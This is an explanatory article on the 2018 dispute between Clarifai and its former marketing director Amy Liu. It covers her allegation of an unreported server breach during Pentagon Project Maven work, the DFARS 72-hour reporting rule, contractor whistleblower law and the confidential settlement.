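# The Clarifai whistleblower case: an alleged security breach during Pentagon work

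## What was Clarifai doing for the Pentagon, and who accused it?

The Clarifai whistleblower case was a dispute between Clarifai, an American maker of image-recognition software, and Amy Liu, its former director of marketing. In 2017 Clarifai was analyzing drone imagery for Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun that year to apply machine learning to military imagery. In June 2018 Liu alleged that a hacker had compromised one of the company's servers in November 2017, during that work. She said the company had failed to tell the Pentagon promptly and had dismissed her for urging it to. Clarifai replied that a bot, a malicious program that runs automatically on an infected computer, had reached one isolated research server and taken nothing. The two sides settled confidentially by December 2018.

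### The company

Matthew Zeiler founded Clarifai in New York in 2013, the year he placed in the top five of the ImageNet challenge, a contest for software that labels photographs. The company's products use convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from many labeled pictures which visual patterns go with which label and can then label new pictures. In 2017 Clarifai had about a hundred customers, including Unilever and BuzzFeed. Clients used the software to find inappropriate images on web forums or to sort goods in online stores, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, the fullest account of the company's turn to defense work.

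Most of these contracts were small, and a few customers brought in the bulk of the revenue. A person with knowledge of the finances told Bloomberg that sales were slow in 2017, when Clarifai also lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research. One former employee called the Pentagon contract a lifeline. Zeiler rejected that description and said the company, which had raised $40 million from investors, had no cash-flow problems. He saw Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department and thought government work could grow faster than commercial work.

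Some staff had understood that Clarifai would not do military work. A few years earlier, employees had discussed two kinds of controversial client, pornography companies and the military. Three people with knowledge of the conversation told Bloomberg that Clarifai decided at the time to avoid both. Zeiler acknowledged the discussions but said he had never ruled out working with the military. When the company took on Maven, some workers resented that it had not discussed the question with them again.

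### Project Maven and the contract

Maven's formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*, its purpose was to have software tag objects in pictures and video from surveillance aircraft and satellites. It started with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Clarifai's part was to detect and count cars and people in drone imagery. This is harder than labeling a whole photograph, because the software has to locate each object separately, and a car or a person seen from the air may take up very little of the frame.

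In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), his response to Liu's allegations, Zeiler wrote that the project used the same version of the technology that any developer could buy. But he also wrote that "the capabilities developed here" would help in disaster response and in search and rescue, which suggests that the team was building something beyond the standard product. He wrote that the goal was "to save the lives of soldiers and civilians alike".

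Clarifai did this work as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's contract was with ECS Federal, a technology company that has been Maven's primary support contractor since September 2017, according to Bloomberg Government. ECS was responsible to the department for the whole job and paid other companies, including Clarifai and Google, to do parts of it. Press accounts in 2018 tended to leave out ECS and write as if the Pentagon had hired Clarifai directly.

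Contract records show the arrangement clearly only for later years. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks technology companies' government contracts, searched federal spending data on three ECS Federal contracts connected with Maven. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) lists $25.2 million in payments to Clarifai and its subsidiary between August 2019 and March 2021, second only to Microsoft's $31.6 million. By then the work included facial recognition and analyzing satellite images. The earliest of the three contracts began in September 2018, after Liu had made her allegations, so these figures do not cover what Clarifai earned in 2017. The data is also incomplete, since Poulson could not find Google among the listed subcontractors even though the Pentagon had confirmed its role.

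Liu said the original contract was worth $7 million for six months, which is the only public figure for it. Clarifai declined to comment on the amount when Bloomberg asked. Most of the company's deals were worth less than $100,000. Three people familiar with the project partly supported Liu's account, telling Bloomberg that Maven was significantly larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals, though they didn't name a sum.

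Liu's figure is high relative to the program's budget. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon allocated $16 million to Maven for fiscal 2018, and $7 million is about 44 percent of that, for one company among several. She could still be right, because the allocation may not have covered all of Maven's spending and part of the contract may have fallen in the previous fiscal year, but the comparison is a reason to treat the figure as her estimate until someone publishes the contract. By all of these accounts, Maven was Clarifai's biggest customer, and the company had a lot to lose if the Pentagon came to doubt its security.

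### What the staff knew

About ten people worked on the project, a sizable part of a company that had fewer than 110 employees in 2018. Zeiler offered the team financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. According to an NPR report, KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons, Some Workers*, the team worked at first in a windowless room with its glass doors covered, and colleagues who walked past didn't know what was going on inside.

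Accounts differ on whether the people in the room knew much more. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to those working on it, and that he had treated no other Clarifai contract this way. One person who had worked directly on the project told NPR anonymously that many on the team were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Other former employees recalled that information came out gradually over the following months, until the team received an email with some details and a brief mention of something called Project Maven.

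Zeiler wrote in his June 2018 statement that every member of the project team knew the nature of the work. He said that Clarifai had told the whole company about the project, as "a government initiative", once it had finalized the initial contract, that all employees had signed nondisclosure agreements, and that two people who no longer wanted to take part had moved to other projects. He told NPR that the contract required secrecy, but that he had briefed everyone he asked to join "before even writing a single line of code", as KQED quotes him.

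Some of this disagreement may be about wording. An announcement of "a government initiative" leaves out that the customer was the military. A briefing on "the nature of the work" could have covered detecting vehicles in aerial video and still left people unsure what the Pentagon would do with the results. The timing is harder to reconcile. If Zeiler briefed everyone before the work began, then either the former employees misremember or the briefing had too little detail for them to count it as an explanation. The two transfers do not settle the matter, since they show only that two people had at some point learned enough to object.

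Neither side has produced a document that would settle the question, such as briefing notes or the email that mentioned Maven. The former employees spoke anonymously, and some of those who talked to NPR may also have talked to Bloomberg, so the two reports may not be independent. Zeiler was defending his own conduct. The effect on the company is reasonably clear. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler's lack of candor about Maven had hurt morale and recruitment and undermined trust, and at least two people left because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. Zeiler and Sean Alger, whom Clarifai hired in May 2018 to run its government business, said that the unease faded as employees learned more about the project. Alger cited a favorable staff poll but gave no numbers.

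### Amy Liu

Liu supported the military use of AI in principle. She was a former Air Force captain who had worked in military intelligence, and as Clarifai's director of marketing she helped draft the pitch for its place in Maven. Her allegations concerned the security of the company's systems and its honesty with the Pentagon about them.

This sets her apart from the better-known protest of the same months. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees demanded that their company leave Maven because they did not want their work to contribute to weapons, and some resigned. Google then said it would not renew its contract. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* connected the two stories by suggesting that, with Google leaving, the Pentagon might have to rely on smaller companies with weaker security. Liu's charge, if true, was an example of that problem,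 and a supporter of Maven could have made it as readily as an opponent.

The whistleblower case is easy to confuse with a later protest at Clarifai that was more like Google's. In January 2019 another employee, Liz O'Sullivan, wrote to Zeiler to ask whether the company's technology would end up in weapons. She resigned after he told a staff meeting that it probably would, and explained her reasons in an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work on Building* (2019). She objected to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

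Liu made her allegations in a written complaint in June 2018, but reports differed on what kind of document it was. SC Media's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project* called it a lawsuit, and ClearanceJobs' *Project Maven Data Breach Alleged in Civil Suit* (2018) treated it as a civil action for wrongful termination. Bloomberg later reported that she had filed it with the Defense Department.

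### Timeline and sources

The public learned of the matter through Wired, which published Tom Simonite's article *Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked* on June 12, 2018. Liu gave an interview for the article. Zeiler at first declined to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was involved in Maven, but he confirmed it in his own statement the day after the article appeared.

| Date | Event | Source |
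|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Clarifai joins Project Maven | Bloomberg |
| September 2017 | ECS Federal starts as Maven's primary support contractor | Bloomberg Government |
| November 7, 2017 | Clarifai discovers the compromised server, according to Liu's complaint | Infosecurity Magazine |
| May 2018 | Clarifai hires Sean Alger to build its government business | Bloomberg |
| June 2018 | Liu files her complaint | Bloomberg |
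| June 12, 2018 | Wired reports her allegations | Wired |
| June 13, 2018 | Zeiler confirms the Maven work and disputes the allegations | Clarifai |
| By December 2018 | Clarifai announces a subsidiary for government work, Neural Net One; Liu declines an interview, citing a settlement | Bloomberg |

Most of the public record comes from four sources. Wired's article is the most important, because Simonite saw Clarifai's initial internal incident report on the compromised server and spoke to people other than Liu. The complaint is public only in part. Liu gave a redacted copy to the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, which printed excerpts in *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server*. Clarifai's side consists of Zeiler's statement and a spokesperson's emails to reporters, which largely repeat it. Bloomberg's later report adds the most about the company and its staff but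 little about the server.

The remaining news coverage from June 2018 mostly summarizes Wired's article and quotes Clarifai's denial. When SC Media or Axios repeats a detail from the incident report, it is relying on the one Wired reporter who saw the document.

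## What happened to the server, and did Clarifai have to report it?

Both sides accept that something malicious got onto a Clarifai server in the fall of 2017. They disagree about how much it could access from there and what the company had to tell the Pentagon.

### The compromised server

According to Wired, Clarifai's internet provider, Cogent, warned the company that one of its servers seemed to be attacking Indiana University. Infected computers often behave this way, because many bots use each machine they take over to look for others.

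The warning fits Zeiler's description of an "untargeted bot", a program that tries large numbers of internet addresses and breaks into any vulnerable machine it finds, without its operator choosing the victim. An intruder who had chosen Clarifai for its military work would have had good reason to avoid drawing attention by attacking a university. But a bot that reaches a machine by chance can have the same access to its files as one sent on purpose, so the lack of targeting is little guide to what this bot could read.

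The employees who wrote the initial incident report thought the exposure might be large, though secondhand accounts of their report differ slightly. Axios wrote that all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data could have been compromised. Cyware's *AI startup Clarifai working on Pentagon's Project Maven was allegedly hacked* lists the items at risk as the code and the company's credentials (passwords or keys) for Amazon Web Services, the cloud service where it stored customer data. Under Cyware's more specific account, the server may have held the keys to the customer data without holding the data itself.

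The phrase "could have been compromised" is an early warning, not a finding. Early in an investigation, investigators may know what a machine held but not what the intruder did with it, so they assume the worst and replace the keys. Clarifai later said an outside security firm had determined that the bot "did not access any data, algorithms or code". Both statements can be true, because an intruder may not access everything it could have.

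The strength of the outside firm's finding depends on the evidence it had. Zeiler did not name the firm in his statement, and its report is not public. An investigator would check the Amazon account's access records to establish that nobody had used the keys, but would need the server's own logs or a record of its outgoing traffic to establish that nobody had copied the code. If those logs and traffic records were missing, a finding of "no access" might mean only that the firm saw no sign of access.

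In the part of the complaint that Infosecurity Magazine printed, Liu alleged that "the binary file" on Clarifai's co-located server "was 'accidentally' deleted" during the company's investigation, destroying some evidence of the breach. A binary file is usually a compiled program, and a co-located server is one that a company owns but keeps in another firm's data center. Her quotation marks around "accidentally" suggest she doubted that it was an accident, but the printed excerpt gives no evidence that anyone deleted the file on purpose. People cleaning up an infected machine in a hurry sometimes delete the malicious program before anyone has copied it. If this file was the bot, the investigators lost the most direct way of learning what it could do. Zeiler disputed the allegations in general terms but did not mention a deletion, so the deletion and the audit could both have happened.

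Zeiler's claim that the research server was separate from the infrastructure customers used is harder to reconcile with the incident report. A company can cut a server off from its main systems and still leave credentials on it, and anyone who copied them could try to open the cloud account from another computer. If the Amazon keys were on the server, its isolation would not have protected the customer data. Either the early report overstated what was there, or "isolated" described only the network connections.

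Zeiler added that government customers "do not utilize Clarifai's infrastructure". This may be true of the finished software, which the Pentagon could have run on its own machines. But the statement does not cover where Clarifai's team kept the code it was writing for Maven or any drone imagery it used to train the software. Nobody has said publicly whether any of that material was on the research server or in the Amazon account.

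Wired also described chat messages that Zeiler sent on November 7, 2017, about machines the server had contacted, including a Defense Department network center. This may not have been a deliberate attack on the military, because the department owns very large blocks of internet addresses, and a bot trying addresses at random would sometimes hit one. If the name came from looking up an address, it may identify only the address's owner. The messages are more useful as evidence that the chief executive was discussing the incident, and a possible Pentagon connection, on the day the complaint says it was discovered.

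### The Russian link

In the complaint, Liu blamed a person or entity from Russia "or that was running an IP address through Russia". Cyware wrote that, according to the incident report, the malware seemed to have come from a computer in Russia. Journalists often dropped these qualifications. VentureBeat's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian source* attributed the alleged hack to "one or more people in Russia", and SC Media wrote of "Russian operatives", which suggests agents of the state. Neither the published parts of the complaint nor the press accounts of the incident report mention the Russian government.

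An IP address is the number that computers use to send data to a particular machine or network on the internet. A server's log normally records the address of the machine that connected to it directly. Intruders commonly work through rented servers or computers they have already infected, so that address may be in a country they have never visited. For example, if staff at Indiana University had looked up the source address of the attack on them, they could have traced it to Clarifai, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the company was behind the attack.

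The evidence supports only a connection from Russia. To identify the person responsible, investigators would need more, such as records from the machine in Russia or code that matched a known group's tools, and nobody has published such evidence. Clarifai disputed that Russian actors had targeted it, but that is compatible with a Russian address appearing in the logs, because an unknown person could have been running an untargeted bot through a Russian machine.

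### What the rule required

The 72-hour rule appears in two sets of regulations. The Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules includes it in a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The other set, 32 CFR Part 236, applies the same duty to every form of agreement with the Pentagon, including grants. The Pentagon revised both in the fall of 2016, about a year before the incident.

A cyber incident is an action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* also defines "compromise" broadly, to include a violation of a system's security policy in which unauthorized disclosure, changes, destruction or loss "may have occurred". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding covered defense information and cyber incident reporting* (2015)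 had the same definition before the incident.

While preparing the final version of Part 236, the Department of Defense (2016) refused a commenter's request to limit the reporting duty to a "successful penetration". A contractor could therefore have a duty to report without proof of theft. Clarifai wrote in its incident report that code and credentials could have been compromised, which is weak evidence of a theft but comes close to what the definition requires.

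The duty applied when an incident affected covered defense information or a covered system, meaning an unclassified system that processed, stored or transmitted such information. It also applied to incidents that disrupted "operationally critical support", but that term covers services such as airlift and logistics, so it is unlikely to matter here. Classified systems came under separate rules.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) required covered defense information to belong to a category that the government controls, such as technical information with a military use and limits on who may see it. In addition, either the Pentagon had to mark or identify the material in the contract and provide it to the contractor, or the contractor had to collect, develop, receive or store it in support of the work. Technical information includes source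 code, so software that a contractor wrote itself could qualify.

A contractor that discovered a reportable incident had several things to do:

- review the affected systems, and any others on its network that the intruder might have reached, for evidence of compromise;
- report to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery;
- send any malicious software it had found and isolated to the department's Cyber Crime Center;
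- preserve images of the affected systems, which are complete copies of their contents, and relevant network records for at least 90 days after the report.

The 72-hour deadline applied even if a contractor had not finished its review. When a commenter questioned whether the deadline was practical, the Department of Defense replied that contractors should report what they had by then and send updates later. The department had used the same deadline since a pilot program in 2008. Contracting officers could not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate, which removed one reason to delay.

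Clarifai was a subcontractor, so the duty to report would have reached it through ECS Federal, which held the main contract. The 2016 revision clarified that the clause had to go into a subcontract when the work required covered defense information, according to the law firm Covington's *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule* (2016). A subcontractor bound by the clause had to report directly to the Pentagon through a website and then give the main contractor the report number the department assigned, so telling ECS Federal alone would not have been enough.

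### Applying the rule

By either side's account, Clarifai probably had a cyber incident, because an unauthorized program was running on its server and apparently attacking other computers. A potential effect was enough to qualify as one, so Zeiler's statement that the bot took nothing does not change this.

Whether Clarifai had to report the incident therefore depends on what the server held or gave access to. Liu's allegation that Clarifai broke the rule holds if the server contained covered Maven material, or if the exposed credentials gave access to such material in the Amazon account. Clarifai's account implies that the server held only the company's own research and offered no route to covered material. If so, the rule did not apply to the incident.

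Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon regarded Maven material as sensitive. *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) exempted the project's technical information from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Lisa Hershman, then the department's acting chief management officer, listed training data, algorithm development and source code among the things to protect, and wrote that an adversary could use them to find weaknesses in the military's AI. She signed the decision on December 18, 2018, more than a year after the incident, and it concerned public disclosure, not contractors' duties. The decision makes it more plausible that some of Clarifai's work was controlled in 2017, but it does not show that any particular file was.

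Clarifai might have been exempt from the clause if its subcontract had covered only the standard product that Zeiler described. The clause did not belong in contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning goods sold to the government in the same form as to everyone else. But Zeiler's statement suggests that the team was also developing something new, and the clause applied to subcontracts for other commercial products and services if they involved covered defense information.

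If the subcontract contained the clause and the incident affected covered material, Clarifai had to report it by about November 10, 2017, three days after the discovery date in the complaint. The deletion might then have been a second violation. If the file was the bot, Clarifai might no longer have had a sample to submit, and it could not have preserved a complete image of the server unless someone had already copied the disk. If the subcontract lacked the clause or the incident affected no covered material, this rule set no deadline, though the subcontract may have had other security terms.

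Neither the subcontract nor an inventory of the server is known to be public, so it remains unclear whether Clarifai had to report. In an early commentary for ClearanceJobs, the former CIA officer Christopher Burgess quoted the reporting duty and wrote that Clarifai would be in serious trouble if the allegation was true. The passage he quoted applies only to incidents affecting covered systems, covered information or critical support, and he did not discuss whether this incident affected any of them. His advice to report even a suspected breach at once was sound for a company unsure of its obligations, because an unnecessary report would have done Clarifai far less harm than missing a reporting deadline on its largest contract.

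### When the Pentagon learned of it

A current and a former employee told Wired that Clarifai did not inform the Pentagon for at least several weeks. According to Wired, Liu alleged in her complaint that the Pentagon had learned of the incident by other means. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai had "notified the relevant team at the Department of Defense", but gave no date. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that the company had not specified in any of its statements when it had told the Pentagon or its customers.

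Zeiler wrote that the company "voluntarily notified customers following a full assessment", which included the outside audit. If the Pentagon was one of those customers, his account supports the two employees, because a security firm is unlikely to have investigated the server and written a report within 72 hours. His statement could also mean that Clarifai told the Pentagon separately and earlier. But if it did so within 72 hours, giving the date would have been the simplest way to answer the most damaging allegation, and the company did not give one.

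The employees' account has limits too, since both spoke anonymously to the same reporter and may not have known if managers or lawyers had filed a report. The three accounts could also all be true, because the Pentagon could have heard of the incident from someone else before Clarifai informed it. That would not have released Clarifai from any duty to report. A filing through the Pentagon's website would have produced a report number and a record that could settle the date. Zeiler mentioned no such filing, and "the relevant team" could equally mean the staff who ran Maven.

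Based on this evidence, Clarifai is more likely to have given notice late than within three days. Whether late notice would have broken the rule depends on the subcontract and on what the server held.

### The rule in 2026

The reporting duty was still in force in early 2026, with the same 72-hour deadline and broad definition of compromise. The government also now pursues contractors over weak security under the False Claims Act, a law against billing it dishonestly. In September 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle one such case, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The government alleged that a laboratory doing military cyber research had gone without antivirus software until December 2021 and that the university had submitted a false security score. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *From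 Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* lists DFARS 252.204-7012 among the clauses at issue, but the allegations concerned missing safeguards, not late reporting. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the corporation denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought the case and received $201,250 of the payment.

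## Why was Liu dismissed, and how was her case resolved?

According to Wired's summary of the complaint, Liu met Caroline McCaffery, Clarifai's general counsel, to discuss the compromised server and said the company should tell the Pentagon. The complaint also describes an instruction to write nothing down. Liu later listed the incident as an agenda item for her manager, and Clarifai dismissed her a few days after that. The company told her that her work did not align with the sales team's.

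### The separation offer and Clarifai's replies

In the part of her complaint that Infosecurity Magazine printed, Liu alleged that Clarifai told her she could either be terminated immediately or sign a separation agreement and resign with six weeks' pay. The agreement included a promise "to not disclose the hack". She seems to have refused to sign, since Clarifai later described her departure as a termination and she discussed the hack with Wired.

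The promise would be important evidence if the agreement mentioned the incident specifically, because that would show that managers had it in mind when they dismissed her. But employers often ask departing staff to keep company business confidential in return for severance pay, and a general clause of that kind would also have covered the server. The printed excerpt paraphrases the agreement without quoting it, so either kind of clause is possible.

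Clarifai said little about why it dismissed Liu. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the company had lawful, legitimate business reasons. Zeiler did not discuss the dismissal in his June 2018 statement, but he defended McCaffery. He wrote that Clarifai especially disputed the account of her role, and that she had "initiated Clarifai's decision to notify customers of the bot incident".

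Zeiler's reply is compatible with Liu's account. McCaffery could have wanted to wait in the first days and then proposed telling customers after the outside audit. In that case, she and Liu disagreed about timing, which the 72-hour rule governs. But if Zeiler is right, McCaffery is less likely to have meant to hide the incident permanently.

The instruction to write nothing down is also ambiguous. Lawyers often tell staff not to speculate in writing about a security incident, because an opponent in a later lawsuit can demand the documents. But the instruction would also have left the Pentagon's investigators with fewer written records.

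### The law on reprisal

The law that best fits Liu's allegations is section 2409 of title 10 of the US Code, now section 4701. It prohibits dismissing or otherwise punishing employees of defense contractors and subcontractors for disclosures that the law protects. Justia's *Contractor employees* (2018) reproduces the text in force at the time.

A disclosure had to meet two conditions. The employee had to reasonably believe that the information was evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract and a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract. The employee also had to give the information to someone listed in the statute. The list covered members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, Pentagon staff who oversee contracts, law enforcement officials, courts, and any manager or other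 employee of the company with responsibility to "investigate, discover, or address misconduct".

Liu's case depended on that last category because, by her account, she had raised the matter only inside Clarifai before she lost her job. Congress added the category in 2013, in the same act that extended the protection to subcontractors' employees, so she would have had no claim under the earlier text.

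The Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigates complaints under this law. The office's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2018), issued about two months after the Clarifai incident, shows how it applied the law in another case. A woman working under the contractor Leidos, through two layers of subcontracts, complained of sexual and racial remarks to a Pentagon official and then to Leidos's program manager. Leidos left her off the short contract that continued the work, although everyone else on the team returned. The Inspector General found that both complaints were protected disclosures and that Leidos had punished her for them.

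The test has two steps. First, a preponderance of the evidence (meaning more likely than not) must show that the disclosure could have been a "contributing factor" in the employee's dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. Second, the employee wins unless the company proves by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

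### Applying the law to Liu

Clarifai was a subcontractor, so the law protected its employees unless an exception applied. The main exception covered work for intelligence agencies. It depended on the customer rather than the kind of work, so Maven's analysis of surveillance footage was not enough to trigger it. An office of the Army Contracting Command, which is not an intelligence agency, handled the main Maven contracts awarded from September 2018. If the arrangement was similar in 2017, the exception would not have applied.

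McCaffery was probably the right person to tell, because dealing with possible violations is a normal part of a general counsel's job. The Inspector General accepted a program manager as a recipient in the Leidos case. It is less clear that Liu's own manager qualified, and an agenda item may have contained too little to count as a disclosure.

Clarifai could have made the better objection that Liu gave McCaffery an opinion about what to do, not information, since McCaffery presumably already knew about the server. If the 72-hour rule applied and they spoke within three days of the discovery, Clarifai had not yet missed the deadline, so Liu was warning of a violation that might still not happen. If they spoke later, Liu could say she was reporting a violation that had already happened. She could also have answered that the intrusion was evidence of weak security on a defense contract.

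Liu did not have to be right about the 72-hour rule, since the law required only a reasonable belief. This helps her considerably, because it is still unknown whether the server held covered defense information. Clarifai's initial incident report had raised the possibility that the company's code and customer data were exposed, and a former intelligence officer working on the Maven account could reasonably have thought that the Pentagon needed to hear about it. The law did not limit protection to security specialists, which would have weakened any argument by Clarifai that a marketing director was in no position to judge.

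No one disputed that Liu had been dismissed, so the question was why. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* explains that an employee can meet the contributing-factor test by showing only that the person who acted against her knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to connect the two. A gap of a few days would almost certainly be short enough. The agenda item would help show knowledge if Liu's manager decided to dismiss her, and the meeting with McCaffery would help if the general counsel took part in the decision.

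If the facts Liu alleged were true, she would probably have passed the first step, and the case would have depended on Clarifai's records. The reason Clarifai gave her is plausible, since sales were slow in 2017 and a company in that position might well replace a marketing director whom the sales team found unhelpful. To prove it by clear and convincing evidence, Clarifai would have needed something from before the disclosure, such as a critical review, complaints from the sales staff or a plan to reorganize the department. It may have had such records, but it has not made any public.

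The Leidos case also shows the risk of offering the wrong reason. Leidos said the woman had left because she resigned. It also listed problems with her work but insisted they had played no part, so the Inspector General did not consider them. The office rejected the resignation argument because she had withdrawn her notice and sent in an updated résumé. If Liu had accepted the offer to resign, Clarifai might have been able to make a similar argument.

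Signing the separation agreement would not necessarily have ended her claim, because under section 2409 no "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" could waive an employee's rights and remedies. Even if she had promised to keep quiet about the hack, Clarifai should not have been able to use that promise to stop her from going to the Inspector General. The law would not have protected an interview with Wired in the same way, because the press is not on its list of who can receive protected disclosures.

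The old text of the law had a gap that favored Clarifai. It forbade reprisals against subcontractors' employees, but the part on remedies named only "the contractor", which the statute defined as a person awarded a contract with an agency. Read literally, this meant ECS Federal, which held the Pentagon contract, and not Clarifai. Clarifai could have argued that, under this section, the Pentagon could not order it to pay or rehire anyone and Liu could not sue it. An investigator or judge might have rejected that reading, since it would have left many subcontractors' employees without a remedy.

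Congress has since closed the gap. The current version of the law, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Contractor employees*, names subcontractors in the provisions on both remedies and lawsuits. It also requires the agency head to notify the employee of the agency's decision in writing within 30 days of receiving the Inspector General's report. It keeps the two-step test and the ban on waivers.

### What did Liu file?

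Bloomberg described the complaint as a filing with the Defense Department, but other reports called it a lawsuit. Wired used that term but also wrote that the complaint went to the Inspector General. Infosecurity Magazine, which saw a copy, called it a lawsuit, and ClearanceJobs called it a civil suit without naming a court or a case number.

Online court dockets show no suit by Liu against Clarifai, though they do show cases brought by others. Law360's *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2022) lists a proposed class action by a user of the dating site OkCupid over her photographs, and RPX's *Cedar Lane Technologies Inc v. Clarifai Inc* (2020) lists a patent dispute. A suit by Liu is therefore unlikely but still possible, because these dockets cover federal courts much better than state ones and a judge can seal a case.

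The timetable in section 2409 also makes a lawsuit less likely. An employee first had to complain to the Inspector General within three years of the reprisal. The Inspector General then had 180 days to report, plus up to 180 more if the employee agreed. The head of the agency had 30 days after receiving the report to order a remedy or refuse one. The employee could sue in federal court, and ask for a jury, only after a refusal or after 210 days without an order.

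Bloomberg dated the complaint to June 2018, and Wired reported on it on June 12, so 210 days after filing would fall between December 28, 2018 and January 8, 2019. Liu had settled by early December. Unless the Pentagon had refused her a remedy unusually quickly, she could not yet have sued under this law.

Liu most likely filed an administrative complaint with the Inspector General, and the press called it a lawsuit. A lawyer may well have drafted it like a lawsuit, with numbered allegations and a formal account of the facts, so a reporter who saw only the document could easily have mistaken it for one. An administrative complaint would also explain why reporters depended on Liu for a copy, since the public can normally read court filings, while the law restricts what the Inspector General may release about a person alleging reprisal. Liu could instead have sued under a law other than Section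 2409, which left an employee's other legal rights intact. Some laws, including the False Claims Act, let a dismissed employee go straight to court, but a lawsuit would explain less of the evidence.

### The settlement

The settlement became public in one sentence of Bloomberg's report on Neural Net One, Clarifai's new subsidiary for government work. Liu declined to be interviewed, saying she had reached a settlement that forbade it. The report puts the launch on a Thursday, and Clarifai (2018) announced the subsidiary in a press release dated Thursday, December 6, 2018. The two sides therefore settled in the six months after Wired's article.

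The settlement terms are not public, nor is any admission by Clarifai or finding by the Inspector General. It is not known whether Clarifai paid Liu or whether she withdrew her complaint. The settlement is weak evidence about who was right, because both sides had other reasons to settle. Clarifai was about to open an office to sell to the Pentagon and had an interest in ending a dispute about its honesty with that customer, whether or not the allegations were true. Liu faced a long wait and the possible gap in her legal remedies.

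The Inspector General may never have reached a conclusion. The Leidos case took about 20 months, judging by the May 2016 date at the start of its file number and the release of the final report in January 2018. If Liu's complaint had taken as long, the investigation would have been far from finished when she settled. Section 2409 did not require the Inspector General to stop because of a settlement, but the office would have had less reason to continue and might have lost its main witness.

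The DoD Inspector General's later report, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), examined how officials supervised four contracts and one cooperative agreement awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. It found that they had monitored the program's contracts properly but had not written down their procedures. Clarifai's first work on Maven predated those awards, and the evaluation did not cover how a subcontractor handled a security incident or an employee.

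The same document also lists the office's classified evaluation of Maven from November 2019 and an audit from June 2020, both of which are closer to Liu's concerns. The audit found that four parts of the Defense Department and two contractors had not consistently protected the data in their AI projects against internal and external threats. The summary doesn't name the contractors. The audit gives some support to the general worry about security in military AI work, but none to the allegations against Clarifai.

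### Clarifai after the complaint

The dispute did not end Clarifai's defense work. The company had already received a two-month extension of its Maven work before Liu filed her complaint, so the extension doesn't show that the Pentagon had considered her allegations and was satisfied. It could show that the Pentagon was untroubled by the incident itself, but only if the officials who approved the extension knew about the server by then.

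The company became much more open about working for the military. After his initial silence about Maven, Zeiler defended the work in his June 2018 statement and said he expected to supply more government customers. In December he told Bloomberg that controversies like the one over Maven would become less common as people saw how useful the technology was. Matt Murphy, an investor on Clarifai's board, called the new focus good "from a patriotic standpoint".

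Neural Net One was to handle all the company's government work from Washington. It planned to bid for contracts with the military and intelligence agencies, and for civilian work ranging from disaster relief to border security. Its office had 11 people, more than a tenth of Clarifai's staff. Zeiler told Bloomberg that staffing issues were one reason for making the subsidiary autonomous, and that the company had spent several months developing an ethics department. Separating the government work would have made it easier to keep employees who objected off it. Sean Alger, who ran the subsidiary, saw a commercial advantage in the protests elsewhere and said Google's withdrawal from the market could only improve his chances.

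Internal disagreement continued under the new structure. In early 2019, Liz O'Sullivan resigned over autonomous weapons, an issue separate from Liu's complaint.

Clarifai later earned far more from Maven than Liu's figure for the first contract, and it was still winning military work years afterward. In April 2025, according to Clarifai (2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory hired it to develop software for analyzing full-motion video, which is close to what it had done for Maven in 2017. The laboratory gave it another order in March 2026, worth about $1.25 million, to analyze imagery with AI. HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026) lists December 2027 as the end date.

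By then Clarifai's founder, Zeiler, was about to leave. In May 2026 the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius (2026) announced that he and Clarifai's core engineering and research team were joining it, and that it would license Clarifai's software for running AI models efficiently. The deal excluded the older image-recognition models and anything related to US government and defense programs. Zeiler's own announcement, Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), adds that the deal also excluded the Clarifai name. The defense contracts therefore stayed with Clarifai when Zeiler moved to Nebius to lead research.
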